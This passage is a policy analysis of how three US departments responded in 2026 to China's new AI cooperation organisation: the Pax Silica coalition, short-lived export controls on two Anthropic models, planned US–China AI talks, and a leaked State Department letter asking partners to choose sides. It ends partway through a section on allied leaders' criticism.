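# Washington's three responses to China's AI organisation in summer 2026, and where they conflict

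## China's AI organisation and the three American tracks

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries founded it on 16 July 2026, at China's initiative, to cooperate on developing and governing artificial intelligence. The United States was not a founding member and was already pursuing its own AI policy abroad along three tracks, each under a different department. The State Department led Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition for securing supplies of AI models, chips, minerals and energy. The Commerce Department had used export law in June to cut foreigners off from two American AI models. The Treasury was preparing talks on AI with Beijing.

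In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI that they could not belong to both the American coalition and a competing one.

### Models, weights and licences

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, but governments have not settled which models qualify. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 left it to a classified process to name "covered frontier models", according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Chen (2026) interviewed for *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, thought the US and Chinese governments might spend part of their first meeting agreeing on a definition. Officials on both sides worry about frontier models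 largely because the best of them can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot easily take it back. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models' weights private and sell access, which they can switch off. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, which gives Beijing something to offer countries that fear dependence on an American supplier. This contrast may not last, since Chen also reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to their most powerful models.

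An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before a technology is sent abroad or shared with foreigners. Foreign access matters more for AI than for most goods. American law also covers the "deemed export", in which a foreign national inside the United States gets access to a controlled technology. If a Canadian engineer opens a controlled model at a desk in California, that counts much like a shipment to Canada.

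### The sequence of events

| Date | Event | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes a world AI cooperation organisation | Premier Li Qiang |
| 12 December 2025 | Seven countries launch Pax Silica | State Department, Jacob Helberg |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Beijing and agree to AI talks | Treasury, Scott Bessent |
| 12 June 2026 | Washington bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Commerce Department, Howard Lutnick |
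| 25–26 June 2026 | Second Pax Silica summit; 35 economies sign a statement on AI | State Department, Helberg |
| 30 June 2026 | Washington withdraws the June controls | Commerce Department, Lutnick |
| 16 July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries found WAICO | China |
| 21 July 2026 | Reuters reports that the AI talks will take place in September | Treasury, Bessent |
| 14 August 2026 | Reuters reports the draft letter | State Department |

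Pax Silica is the oldest of the three tracks. Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. He had earlier advised the head of the software company Palantir, served on the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission and written a book on the contest over technology. At a January 2026 event, which the Hudson Institute published as *Pax Silica* (2026), he argued that the coalition was necessary because chip production depended too heavily on one volatile place and rivals were turning supply chains into tools of coercion. He estimated that the members held roughly 76 percent of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity, so they could plan together how to reduce their dependence.

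Helberg also said of the initiative that "it's actually not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". That is hard to take entirely at face value, because in the same conversation he complained of a country that floods markets to sink its competitors, and credited China's export controls with alerting companies to the state of their supply chains. Still, the grievance he described was about minerals and factories, not a Chinese-led organisation for AI governance.

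The coalition works through a general declaration and separate agreements between Washington and individual partners. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, calls this a hub-and-spoke model, in which the United States is at the centre and draws on each partner's strengths, such as refining minerals or packaging chips. Membership grew quickly, from seven signatories at the launch to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

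The track with Beijing was the second to begin. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May (Heritage Foundation, *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026). On the first day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He said such talks were possible because the United States was ahead.

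The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on what the leaders agreed at the summit covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but not AI. The clearest confirmation of an agreement on AI came from the Chinese side four days after the summit. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), Guo said the two heads of state had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

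Trump was more equivocal. In a Fox News interview transcribed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he said that competitors would find it hard to agree on guardrails, then said he wanted some. American and Chinese officials had already held a first AI dialogue in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but it produced no joint statement or specific project.

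Commerce acted next, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export control powers of its kind.

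Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to his announcement, which Fox Business quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, they had covered exports (including deemed exports), re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The second Pax Silica summit, which Helberg chaired in Washington on 25 and 26 June, fell within those eighteen days. Governments there discussed building AI together while an American ban barred citizens of every foreign country represented from using two of the most capable models. I found nothing in accounts of the summit to indicate that the overlap was deliberate.

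That meeting produced two kinds of commitment. Some governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration itself. Kazakhstan was one of the newcomers Helberg announced, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). A larger group of 35 signed a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It consists of shared aims: light regulation, joint research, private investment and cooperation on supply chains. The State Department later addressed its draft letter to this larger group.

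### WAICO and the weeks after it

China announced its plan for an AI organisation almost a year before the founding agreement was signed. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), and Xi promoted it again at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026. The other founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica three weeks before the signing.

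Xi presented the organisation the next day as an answer to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries that have little say over how AI develops. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, speaking at the same event, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. In *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, the Western reporters Chen, Hall and Baptista (2026) described a speech that promoted open-source technology and challenged American influence over the rules for AI. Both readings can be right, because an offer of technology and a say in decisions is attractive to poorer countries and also helps China gather support as a rival to the United States.

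Five days after the signing, Chen reported from Beijing that American and Chinese officials would hold their AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, and that Bessent would lead the American side. Trump confirmed the plan on 23 July, according to Asia Times. The meeting took place as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

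The draft letter became public on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. TechCentral carried the Reuters report in full. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department meant to send it or whether officials might still change it. The number of recipients is also slightly uncertain. Reuters reported 35 addressees, but Tanner and colleagues count the United States as one of the 35 signatories, which would leave 34 foreign governments to write to.

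### How far these were responses to WAICO

All three tracks began before WAICO existed. Pax Silica was seven months old by then, and the agreement to hold AI talks was two months old. Lutnick had already withdrawn the June controls, sixteen days before the signing in Shanghai. It is therefore imprecise to call the tracks Washington's "response" to the Chinese organisation. Washington was responding to China's strength in minerals and technology, or to the dangers of frontier models, and the immediate trigger for Commerce's controls seems to have been a suspected flaw in one company's safeguards.

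Pax Silica may have been partly an attempt to get ahead of WAICO, though there is little evidence that it was. Li had proposed the Chinese organisation four and a half months before Helberg launched the coalition, so American officials could have had it in mind. But Helberg's own explanation was about supply chains, and the State Department later gave the same one. The department's *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project 3*, a notice inviting grant applications, describes Pax Silica as its flagship effort to strengthen the security of AI supply chains.

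The letter is the only American move in the table that responds directly to WAICO, and it came from the department that already ran the coalition. It did not mention China by name, but an American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". Reuters also reported that Kazakhstan's double membership had caused alarm in Washington.

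That division of labour may explain some of what followed. Helberg's job is to recruit and keep partners, Lutnick's department decides which technologies foreigners may have, and Bessent deals with Beijing on AI alongside trade. These officials serve one president and may well coordinate in private, but there are few public signs of it. One is that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, also attended the June summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). However, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that the guidance the Commerce Department issued in March did not mention Pax Silica or how the coalition would fit with the American AI Export Program.

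A foreign ministry whose country received the letter would have to interpret it in light of Washington's other actions that summer. In June the United States had cut off that country's citizens from two leading American models without warning, then restored their access. In July news had emerged that Bessent would soon discuss AI with the Chinese government, whose organisation the ministry was now supposed to avoid. The ministry might conclude that these were parts of one strategy, in which Washington builds a bloc, guards its best technology and negotiates from strength. Or it might conclude that three departments were each pursuing their own business and that partners would suffer from the contradictions. Do the three tracks support or weaken one another, and how does the letter affect them?

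## The draft letter of August 2026

The only public wording from the State Department's draft is three sentences and a two-word phrase that Reuters quoted on 14 August. A foreign ministry trying to work out what Washington wanted would have had to start from those quotations.

### The wording

The quoted passage begins "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." This is a criticism of hedging, the practice of keeping ties with two rival powers so as to depend on neither. In TechCentral's reprint, the department then describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and urges governments to "choose deliberately" on AI.

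The most important sentence is about other memberships. The department wrote that a country's signature is incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". This rules out another initiative only if it duplicates Pax Silica and its expectations of members conflict with Washington's. A government in both coalitions could dispute either point. It could argue, for instance, that Pax Silica is mainly about minerals, chips and energy, while WAICO is about developing and governing AI. The quoted lines do not list forbidden organisations or specify who would judge such an argument, though in practice it would presumably be the State Department.

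The American official who spoke to Reuters anonymously said officials had drafted the letter to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". This is a simpler and harsher rule than the one in the draft. The official's account makes joining WAICO disqualifying in itself, whereas under the draft's wording somebody would first have to find a conflict between the two sets of expectations.

The department said all this without mentioning China, in keeping with the coalition's earlier texts. The *Pax Silica Declaration* complained of overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices", all familiar American grievances about China, but did not name it either. The omission makes such texts easier to sign for governments that trade heavily with China. In a letter about exclusion, however, it means the recipient has to infer which organisation the rule covers.

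The letter would still have marked a change of tone. In December 2025 the State Department called Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" and denied that it was about isolating others, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Reuters wrote in August that the United States hoped that pressing countries to choose would starve China of resources in the race to build the most sophisticated AI. It did not attribute that aim to the draft or the official, so it may be the reporter's own reading.

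China's embassy in Washington replied that China opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances". The spokesman's quoted remarks did not address whether a country could belong to both coalitions. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", neither confirming nor disowning the draft.

### Who would receive it and who could lose by it

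The draft letter is addressed to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, but the condition in the quoted lines concerns the Pax Silica Declaration, which some of them have never signed.

Bahrain, for example, had not joined Pax Silica when its ambassador signed the statement at the June summit, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). It therefore has no membership to lose, and the letter would give its government advance notice of a condition on joining later. Under the quoted wording, Bahrain could even join WAICO and keep its signature on the June statement.

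Kazakhstan's position is different because it signed both American texts. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* records that Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, signed the statement in Washington. Kazakhstan is therefore both an addressee of the letter and a member that Washington could exclude.

The State Department published the full list of 35 names on 26 June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Next Web was therefore wrong to write in August that, until the names surfaced, nobody outside Washington could say whom the United States was asking to choose. Counts of Pax Silica's members differ because governments kept joining over the summer and because analysts disagree about whether to include the European Union and Taiwan.

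The estimates below assume that the United States is one of the statement's 35 signatories, which leaves 34 recipients, and that every other Pax Silica member also signed.

| Source of the count | Pax Silica members, including the US | Recipients that are members | Recipients that are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helberg in June, reported by Jewish Insider | 22 | 21 | 13 |
| ITIF, August | 25 | 24 | 10 |
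| Bean, counting the EU and Taiwan | 26 | 25 | 9 |

By ITIF's count, the closest in date to the Reuters report, at most 24 governments could lose a membership and at least ten could not. These figures are limits because the second assumption may be wrong, and each member that did not sign the statement would move from the first group to the second. Italy may be one such member, since it signed the Declaration only at the end of July.

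Even among the members, very few would have had to do anything. Kazakhstan, the only one known to have joined WAICO, would have had to leave it. The others would have had to stay out, and most of them had shown no public sign of wanting to join.

### What a non-binding coalition can withhold

Neither text that governments signed gives Washington a right to demand exclusivity. The June statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of phrases such as "we express our desire" and "we aspire". The Declaration is a little firmer in tone, but it is also a list of intentions. It has no clause on other memberships, withdrawal, expulsion or penalties. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called it "non-binding" two days after the launch. The letter would have added a condition that no government had agreed to when it signed.

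The State Department could find some support in the Declaration, whose signatories recognised the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". An American official might argue that a member of a Chinese-led AI organisation offers a route to such access. However, the passage is about enforcing "our respective policies", which suggests that each government sets its own.

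A more useful passage for Washington is the Declaration's promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners," which covers the full range of AI technology. The Declaration does not define a trusted partner, so Washington could decide that a WAICO member is not one without contradicting the text.

Pax Silica's lack of legal force also weakens its members' position. A treaty organisation normally has rules that its members must follow before they can expel one another, but a Pax Silica signatory has no such protection. Washington could stop inviting it to summits or leave its officials out of joint projects, and that government would have no council or court to appeal to. However, Washington could not use Pax Silica to compel any government to leave WAICO.

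According to Reuters, the benefit of membership over merely signing the statement is access to shared investment opportunities. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this access the carrot and exclusion the stick. A partner might lose more if American officials delayed its separate agreement with Washington, which they could do without expelling anyone or giving a reason. For a country like Bahrain, they could withhold admission.

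How much this would frighten a government depends on what it expects to gain. Bean, who broadly favours the coalition, notes that critics call it unfocused as well as non-binding. A country may lose little by being excluded from an unfocused group, particularly if it deals with Washington mainly through other channels.

Some coverage gave the threat more weight than Reuters' report supports. In *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations*, El-Taher (2026) warned that countries relying on American-linked technology might face export controls on advanced semiconductors. That could happen, but the only sanction Reuters described in the draft is exclusion from the coalition, and the Commerce Department can impose chip controls without a letter from the State Department.

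Reuters also did not report how long a government would have to answer, who would decide to exclude it, or whether it could return after leaving WAICO. The deadline is probably the most important omission, because without one Kazakhstan could reply that it was studying the matter and carry on as before.

### How strong the evidence is

All the information about the letter comes from Reuters, which saw one draft and quoted one anonymous official. The Next Web, Stanciuc and El-Taher all worked from the Reuters report. The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* and TechCentral's article have the same quotations because both are reprints. The number of articles about the letter is therefore not independent confirmation.

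This is still fairly good evidence that the draft exists. Reuters reviewed the document and spoke to an official who explained its purpose, and the State Department did not call it a forgery when it had the chance.

The evidence that the draft was settled American policy is much weaker. Reuters reported that the official wanted anonymity because internal discussions were continuing, which suggests that the government had not yet decided. Reuters did not report who would sign the letter, or whether the White House, Commerce or the Treasury had approved it. The official also defended the idea, and may therefore have been speaking for one side of an internal argument.

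### What happened to the letter

News searches on 6 December 2026 found no report that the State Department had sent the letter, changed it or dropped it. El-Taher wrote on 16 August that it had not been sent. On 12 September a Chinese-language report, 蕃新聞's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), still described Washington as preparing its demand, but it cited the previous month's Reuters story and may have had no newer information.

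The silence is some evidence that the department never sent the letter. The draft leaked before it had reached anyone abroad, and a final version sent to 34 governments would have been harder to keep secret. But American diplomats could have delivered the same message in private conversations, which would leave much less trace.

Publication may also have made sending the letter less necessary. After 14 August any addressee could read the main points in the press, while the department did not have to defend the text or carry out the threat. It is hard to tell whether this deterred anyone. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that WAICO had grown from 29 members to 38 by 19 August. That was five days after the Reuters report, so some or all of the nine new members may have decided to join before they could have read it. They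 do not seem to have come from Pax Silica, since 蕃新聞 still named Kazakhstan in September as the only country in both groups.

Singapore offers a better test, because it was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and had an invitation to join WAICO. On 9 September the government said it would consider the invitation alongside its broader dealings with China and others, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Teo is the minister for digital development. Analysts quoted by 蕃新聞 warned that joining could expose Singapore to American technology sanctions. A close American partner was therefore openly considering joining WAICO, which the draft was meant to rule out, nearly four weeks after the draft became public.

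Washington did not exclude Singapore for this. In November Singapore joined the United States and eight other Pax Silica members in signing the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The agreement provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

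Singapore's signature does not prove that the State Department had abandoned the idea behind the letter, because the quoted lines rule out membership of a conflicting initiative, not consideration of an invitation to join one. Kazakhstan's absence from the ten signatories also proves little, since about fourteen other members did not sign, on ITIF's August count, and nobody has suggested that Washington was punishing all of them.

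The San Francisco Declaration does show another way for Washington to favour some partners over others. Washington can offer closer cooperation to a few members and leave the others' status unchanged, without expelling anyone or issuing an ultimatum. That approach also lets a government like Singapore's keep its options open. On 21 November, at the end of a visit to China, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore wanted to remain open to both American and Chinese technology (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*).

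## The case that the tracks form one policy

No official seems to have argued in a single speech that Pax Silica, the export controls and the talks with Beijing belong together. But Jacob Helberg at the State Department, Scott Bessent at the Treasury and Michael Kratsios at the White House have each supplied parts of the argument, and the parts fit together fairly well:

1. Leadership in AI rests on supply chains that no country controls alone, so the United States needs partners.
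2. Partners who share chips, minerals and models have to be reliable, because any of them could let sensitive technology reach a rival.
3. The most capable models can do serious damage in the wrong hands, so Washington has to control how companies release them.
4. Talking to a rival is safe and useful as long as the United States is ahead.

If all four are true, the tracks support one another. The coalition helps keep the United States ahead, the controls protect that lead, and the lead gives Bessent something to bargain with.

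### Partners, and why they must be reliable

In the January talk that the Hudson Institute published, Helberg said the United States had to win three contests: to make the best technology, to take the largest share of the world market and to secure its supply chains. Insecure supply chains would hurt the technology, because a shortage of chips delays data centres and then the work on models. The United States lacks some of what it needs. Some very large American chip companies own no factories, and Helberg thought that Singapore, which makes about a tenth of the world's semiconductors, also had more sophisticated ports than the United States. He told Congress in February that "dependency is vulnerability", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

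Helberg addressed the partners' side of the bargain in his June essay, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He argued that if forty governments each build a national cloud and a national model, they will spend billions copying last year's technology for markets too small to support it. He gave 5G as a counterexample. The United States had no company that made the core equipment, so American firms bought it from allies and concentrated on the software that runs over it. He called Pax Silica "a coalition of capabilities" and denied that it was a fortress. He also told the Financial Times that no other grouping was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy" (quoted in Brussels Report, 2026).

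The 5G example is less reassuring for a small country than Helberg suggests. American firms could choose among several allied suppliers, but a country that wants a frontier model chooses mainly between American and Chinese companies.

Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, accepts the first premise. AI depends on chips, data centres, cables, satellites, and inputs such as minerals, patents, electricity and water, and he thinks that not even the United States can provide all of these alone. He considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of countries to work on the problem. But he found few tangible results, and his support depends on seeing some by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026, such as investments, agreements to buy minerals or the start of building work. The working groups promised in November's San Francisco Declaration fall well short of that. If the coalition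 delivers little, it will add little to the American lead on which the rest of the argument depends.

Helberg explained the second premise with an example about ports. He said at Hudson that Pax Silica members are integrating their supply chains for a generation, so Washington does not want to learn that a foreign military owns a partner's biggest port. He wanted members to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He also acknowledged that selling more technology abroad wins market share but gives more people the chance to copy it or pass it on. His answer was "trust but verify", with strict standards and technical safeguards for partners.

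At least one partner seems to accept this. The United Arab Emirates proposed a platform that would show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News. The UAE made the offer to influence the coalition's rules while they were still open, but by volunteering for inspection it also conceded that its reliability is a fair question.

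### Controlled release and talks from strength

The export controls are harder to fit into a strategy of sharing. On 25 June, while the ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models was still in force, Helberg told the Pax Silica summit that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports both this remark and his description of a "very careful, deliberate approach to managing the release of our most advanced models", which he said was meant to avoid attacks on friends and partners. The two remarks are compatible if restrictions are rare and short.

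A sound argument supports the second remark. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, so defenders who have it before criminals do can repair the weaknesses in time. Bessent said in May that the Treasury was working with the eleven largest banks to make such repairs and would then move on to smaller ones (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). CNBC reported that Anthropic had said it would first release its Mythos model only to selected business partners.

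Staged release can protect allies too, because a bank in Tokyo runs much of the same software as a bank in New York. But it protects them better if their own engineers are among the early users. The third premise therefore supports delaying access for the general public more clearly than treating Americans differently from everyone else.

The fourth premise is Bessent's. He told CNBC in May that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" on AI with the Chinese because "we are in the lead", and he doubted the talks would happen if China were as far ahead. Lawder adds that Bessent thought keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that it explained Beijing's interest in guardrails. He doesn't explain his reasoning in either account, but presumably a country that is behind has more to gain from limits, and its rival can walk away from a bad bargain. He also chose a fairly safe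 subject. Both governments would suffer if criminals or terrorists got hold of a powerful model, so neither would be making a concession by helping to prevent it.

Bessent wanted more from the talks, and spoke of setting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" for AI models and then rolling them out to the world. On this view, the talks are another way to spread American rules, alongside the coalition.

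This is the least secure of the four premises. Bessent did not say how large the lead has to be, and by August Reuters was reporting rapid gains by Chinese open-weight models, in the article that The Jerusalem Post carried. If talks make sense only while the United States is well ahead, the case for them weakens just as Chinese models become as dangerous as American ones. A lead may not be necessary either, since Washington and Moscow signed their first agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal.

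### The letter as a membership rule

A group that shares sensitive goods needs a rule about who belongs. Helberg's port example implies that a member's dealings with outsiders concern the other members if they could expose what the group shares. The draft letter extended this idea from ports to organisations. The official who defended the letter to Reuters also treated membership of a Chinese initiative as a reason to doubt a partner.

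The draft letter's rule against conflicting memberships is not unusual. NATO's founding treaty has a similar rule in Article 8, where members promise not to enter any international engagement that conflicts with the treaty. But NATO's members accepted that promise when they joined.

The Cold War also offers an answer to the charge that Washington forbids others what it does itself. American presidents negotiated with the Soviet Union for decades, and nobody thought this entitled Norway to join the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. A government in talks with a rival still represents its own side and can leave at any time, whereas one that joins the rival's organisation adds to its numbers and legitimacy and may take on its aims. The United States and China also have business that other countries cannot do for them, since their companies make the models that both governments want to keep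 from criminals.

I think this distinction holds. Whether it justifies the letter depends on how much WAICO requires of its members, and an organisation for AI cooperation presumably requires less than a military alliance.

Before WAICO existed, the White House had given another reason to stay out of such organisations. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told governments in New Delhi in February that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". He advised them against international efforts that were purely symbolic or that took away their self-determination. He was criticising forums such as the United Nations' dialogue on AI, but the advice applies equally to the new organisation in Shanghai.

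Helberg's remarks in January suggest a milder rule than the letter's. Ken Moriyasu of Nikkei Asia asked him at Hudson whether countries with large mineral reserves and good relations with China, such as Kazakhstan and Indonesia, were too much "on the fence" to join Pax Silica. Helberg answered "probably not". He said minerals were less sensitive than chip manufacturing, and that to compete "you have to meet people where they are". That implies stricter terms for countries that handle advanced chips than for those that mine ore, a distinction that does not appear in the quoted lines of the letter.

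A defender of the letter could reasonably distinguish good relations with Beijing from membership of its organisation, but the State Department's own plans were more flexible. Bean notes that the second phase of Pax Pass, the department's project for speeding shipments of AI goods through ports, includes Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica. Indonesia later helped found WAICO.

### Different ideas of sovereignty

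Washington asks its partners to be reliable, but what it offers in return is less clear because officials disagree about "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it uses.

Kratsios treated the wish for sovereignty as legitimate. In his New Delhi speech he said that no country could realistically make every part of an AI system itself, but that any country could buy American technology, adapt it to local languages and keep sensitive data at home. "They build it; it's yours", he said of American companies. He also announced new sources of finance for developing countries and a National Champions Initiative, which would bring partners' own AI companies into American export packages.

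Four months later, Helberg ridiculed governments in his essay for pledging "a sovereign cloud, a sovereign model, a national champion of their very own". He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the ability to create something new rather than own a copy of what exists.

Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay from late June, counts these as two theories and infers a third from the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. In that theory, Washington decides whether partners can use the best models, regardless of what those partners own. The third theory is an interpretation, because Commerce published no view on sovereignty. The essay concedes in a note that the department may mainly have wanted Anthropic to take the models offline for everyone.

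Kratsios and Helberg disagree less than their wording suggests. If a government wanted an AI system for its courts that works in the national language, Kratsios would advise it to buy American chips, adapt an American open-source model and call the result sovereign. Helberg would probably approve of the same purchase, as long as the country didn't also try to build its own underlying model. Both want partners to build on American technology, and both think self-sufficiency is a waste of money.

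Consensus Drift finds a possible common policy in the tracks and calls it "managed interdependence". Washington would accept that partners want control, pursue that control within a group of allies and let partners help build the systems they depend on. The policy still lacks assurance, or confidence that access will survive elections and changes of policy. Neither Kratsios nor Helberg addressed that in the statements the essay examines.

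### One policy or three departments?

Some evidence supports the sceptical view that the three departments simply pursued their own aims, and that calling the result one policy is a rationalisation. On the day Bessent explained why the United States could talk to China, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. According to Lawder, Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals and that such decisions belonged to Commerce. It is odd for the official in charge of AI talks with Beijing not to know that his own government had approved these sales. At the June summit, Helberg did not respond to questions from The National about Anthropic.

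The best reply is that departments can carry out one policy without planning every step together if they share the same goals. Kratsios traced the administration's approach to its AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. Helberg said at Hudson that Pax Silica serves the same plan, and that he had co-hosted the event where Trump presented the plan. The plan predates Pax Silica, the June order to Anthropic and the agreement to hold talks with Beijing.

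Officials have also defended one another's decisions. In June a State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding". On 16 July, the day China and its partners founded WAICO, Helberg told the South China Morning Post that the Anthropic restrictions were meant to prevent cyberattacks on the United States and its allies (Seth 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*). He had earlier defended some sales of Nvidia chips to China as part of the effort to spread American technology, as Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported. The projects also overlap in practice. Bean points out that shipping data from Pax Pass could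 help officials enforce export controls on chips.

This reply shows that the tracks can be reconciled, but it is weaker evidence that anyone designed them together. The Action Plan's pillars are broad enough to cover almost any AI policy. Most of the public defence came from the State Department after another department had acted, and diplomats defend their government's decisions whether or not they helped make them.

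A Commerce rule that favoured Pax Silica members over other foreigners would be better evidence of a single policy. The June order made no such distinction. It may be an unfair test, because it was an emergency measure against one company, but it was an obvious chance for a government with a single policy to show its partners the benefits of membership.

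## The case that the tracks undercut one another

The critics' case also begins with the June order against Anthropic. Britain had helped found Pax Silica six months earlier, but Washington refused its request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The European Union was preparing to join the coalition when the order came. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe", European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*.

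Three arguments follow from this episode and the draft letter. A partner will not promise exclusivity to a supplier that may cut it off. Demanding that partners choose sides makes China's claim to offer the open alternative more credible. And Washington cannot easily call partners disloyal for engaging with Beijing's AI diplomacy while seeking its own dialogue with Beijing.

Most of the people cited in support of these arguments were reacting to the Anthropic order, not the letter. The leaders of Canada and France, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an Emirati official and an executive at the AI company Cohere all commented in June or early July, before China founded WAICO and before anyone had asked them about choosing between coalitions. The analysts Rui Ma and Ian Bremmer responded to the letter itself in August.

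### What Carney and Macron said

On 14 June, two days after the order, Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada said during a visit to Ireland that the situation "can happen with overreliance on certain models" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He did not blame Washington. "Nobody has done anything wrong", he said, but he thought it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". He also said it was never a good idea "to have one option".

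Carney connected this to Canada's wider effort to depend less on the United States, which takes more than 70 percent of Canadian exports. Buying from a second American company would give Canada little protection, because the US government can restrict that company too. OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 later in June because of government concerns, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

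President Emmanuel Macron of France was blunter on 17 June, at the end of the G7 summit in Evian. DW quoted him as saying "We won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could switch the models off overnight. He argued that wider access to Mythos was in Washington's own interest (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Newsday (2026) reported that he also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation between democracies broke down.

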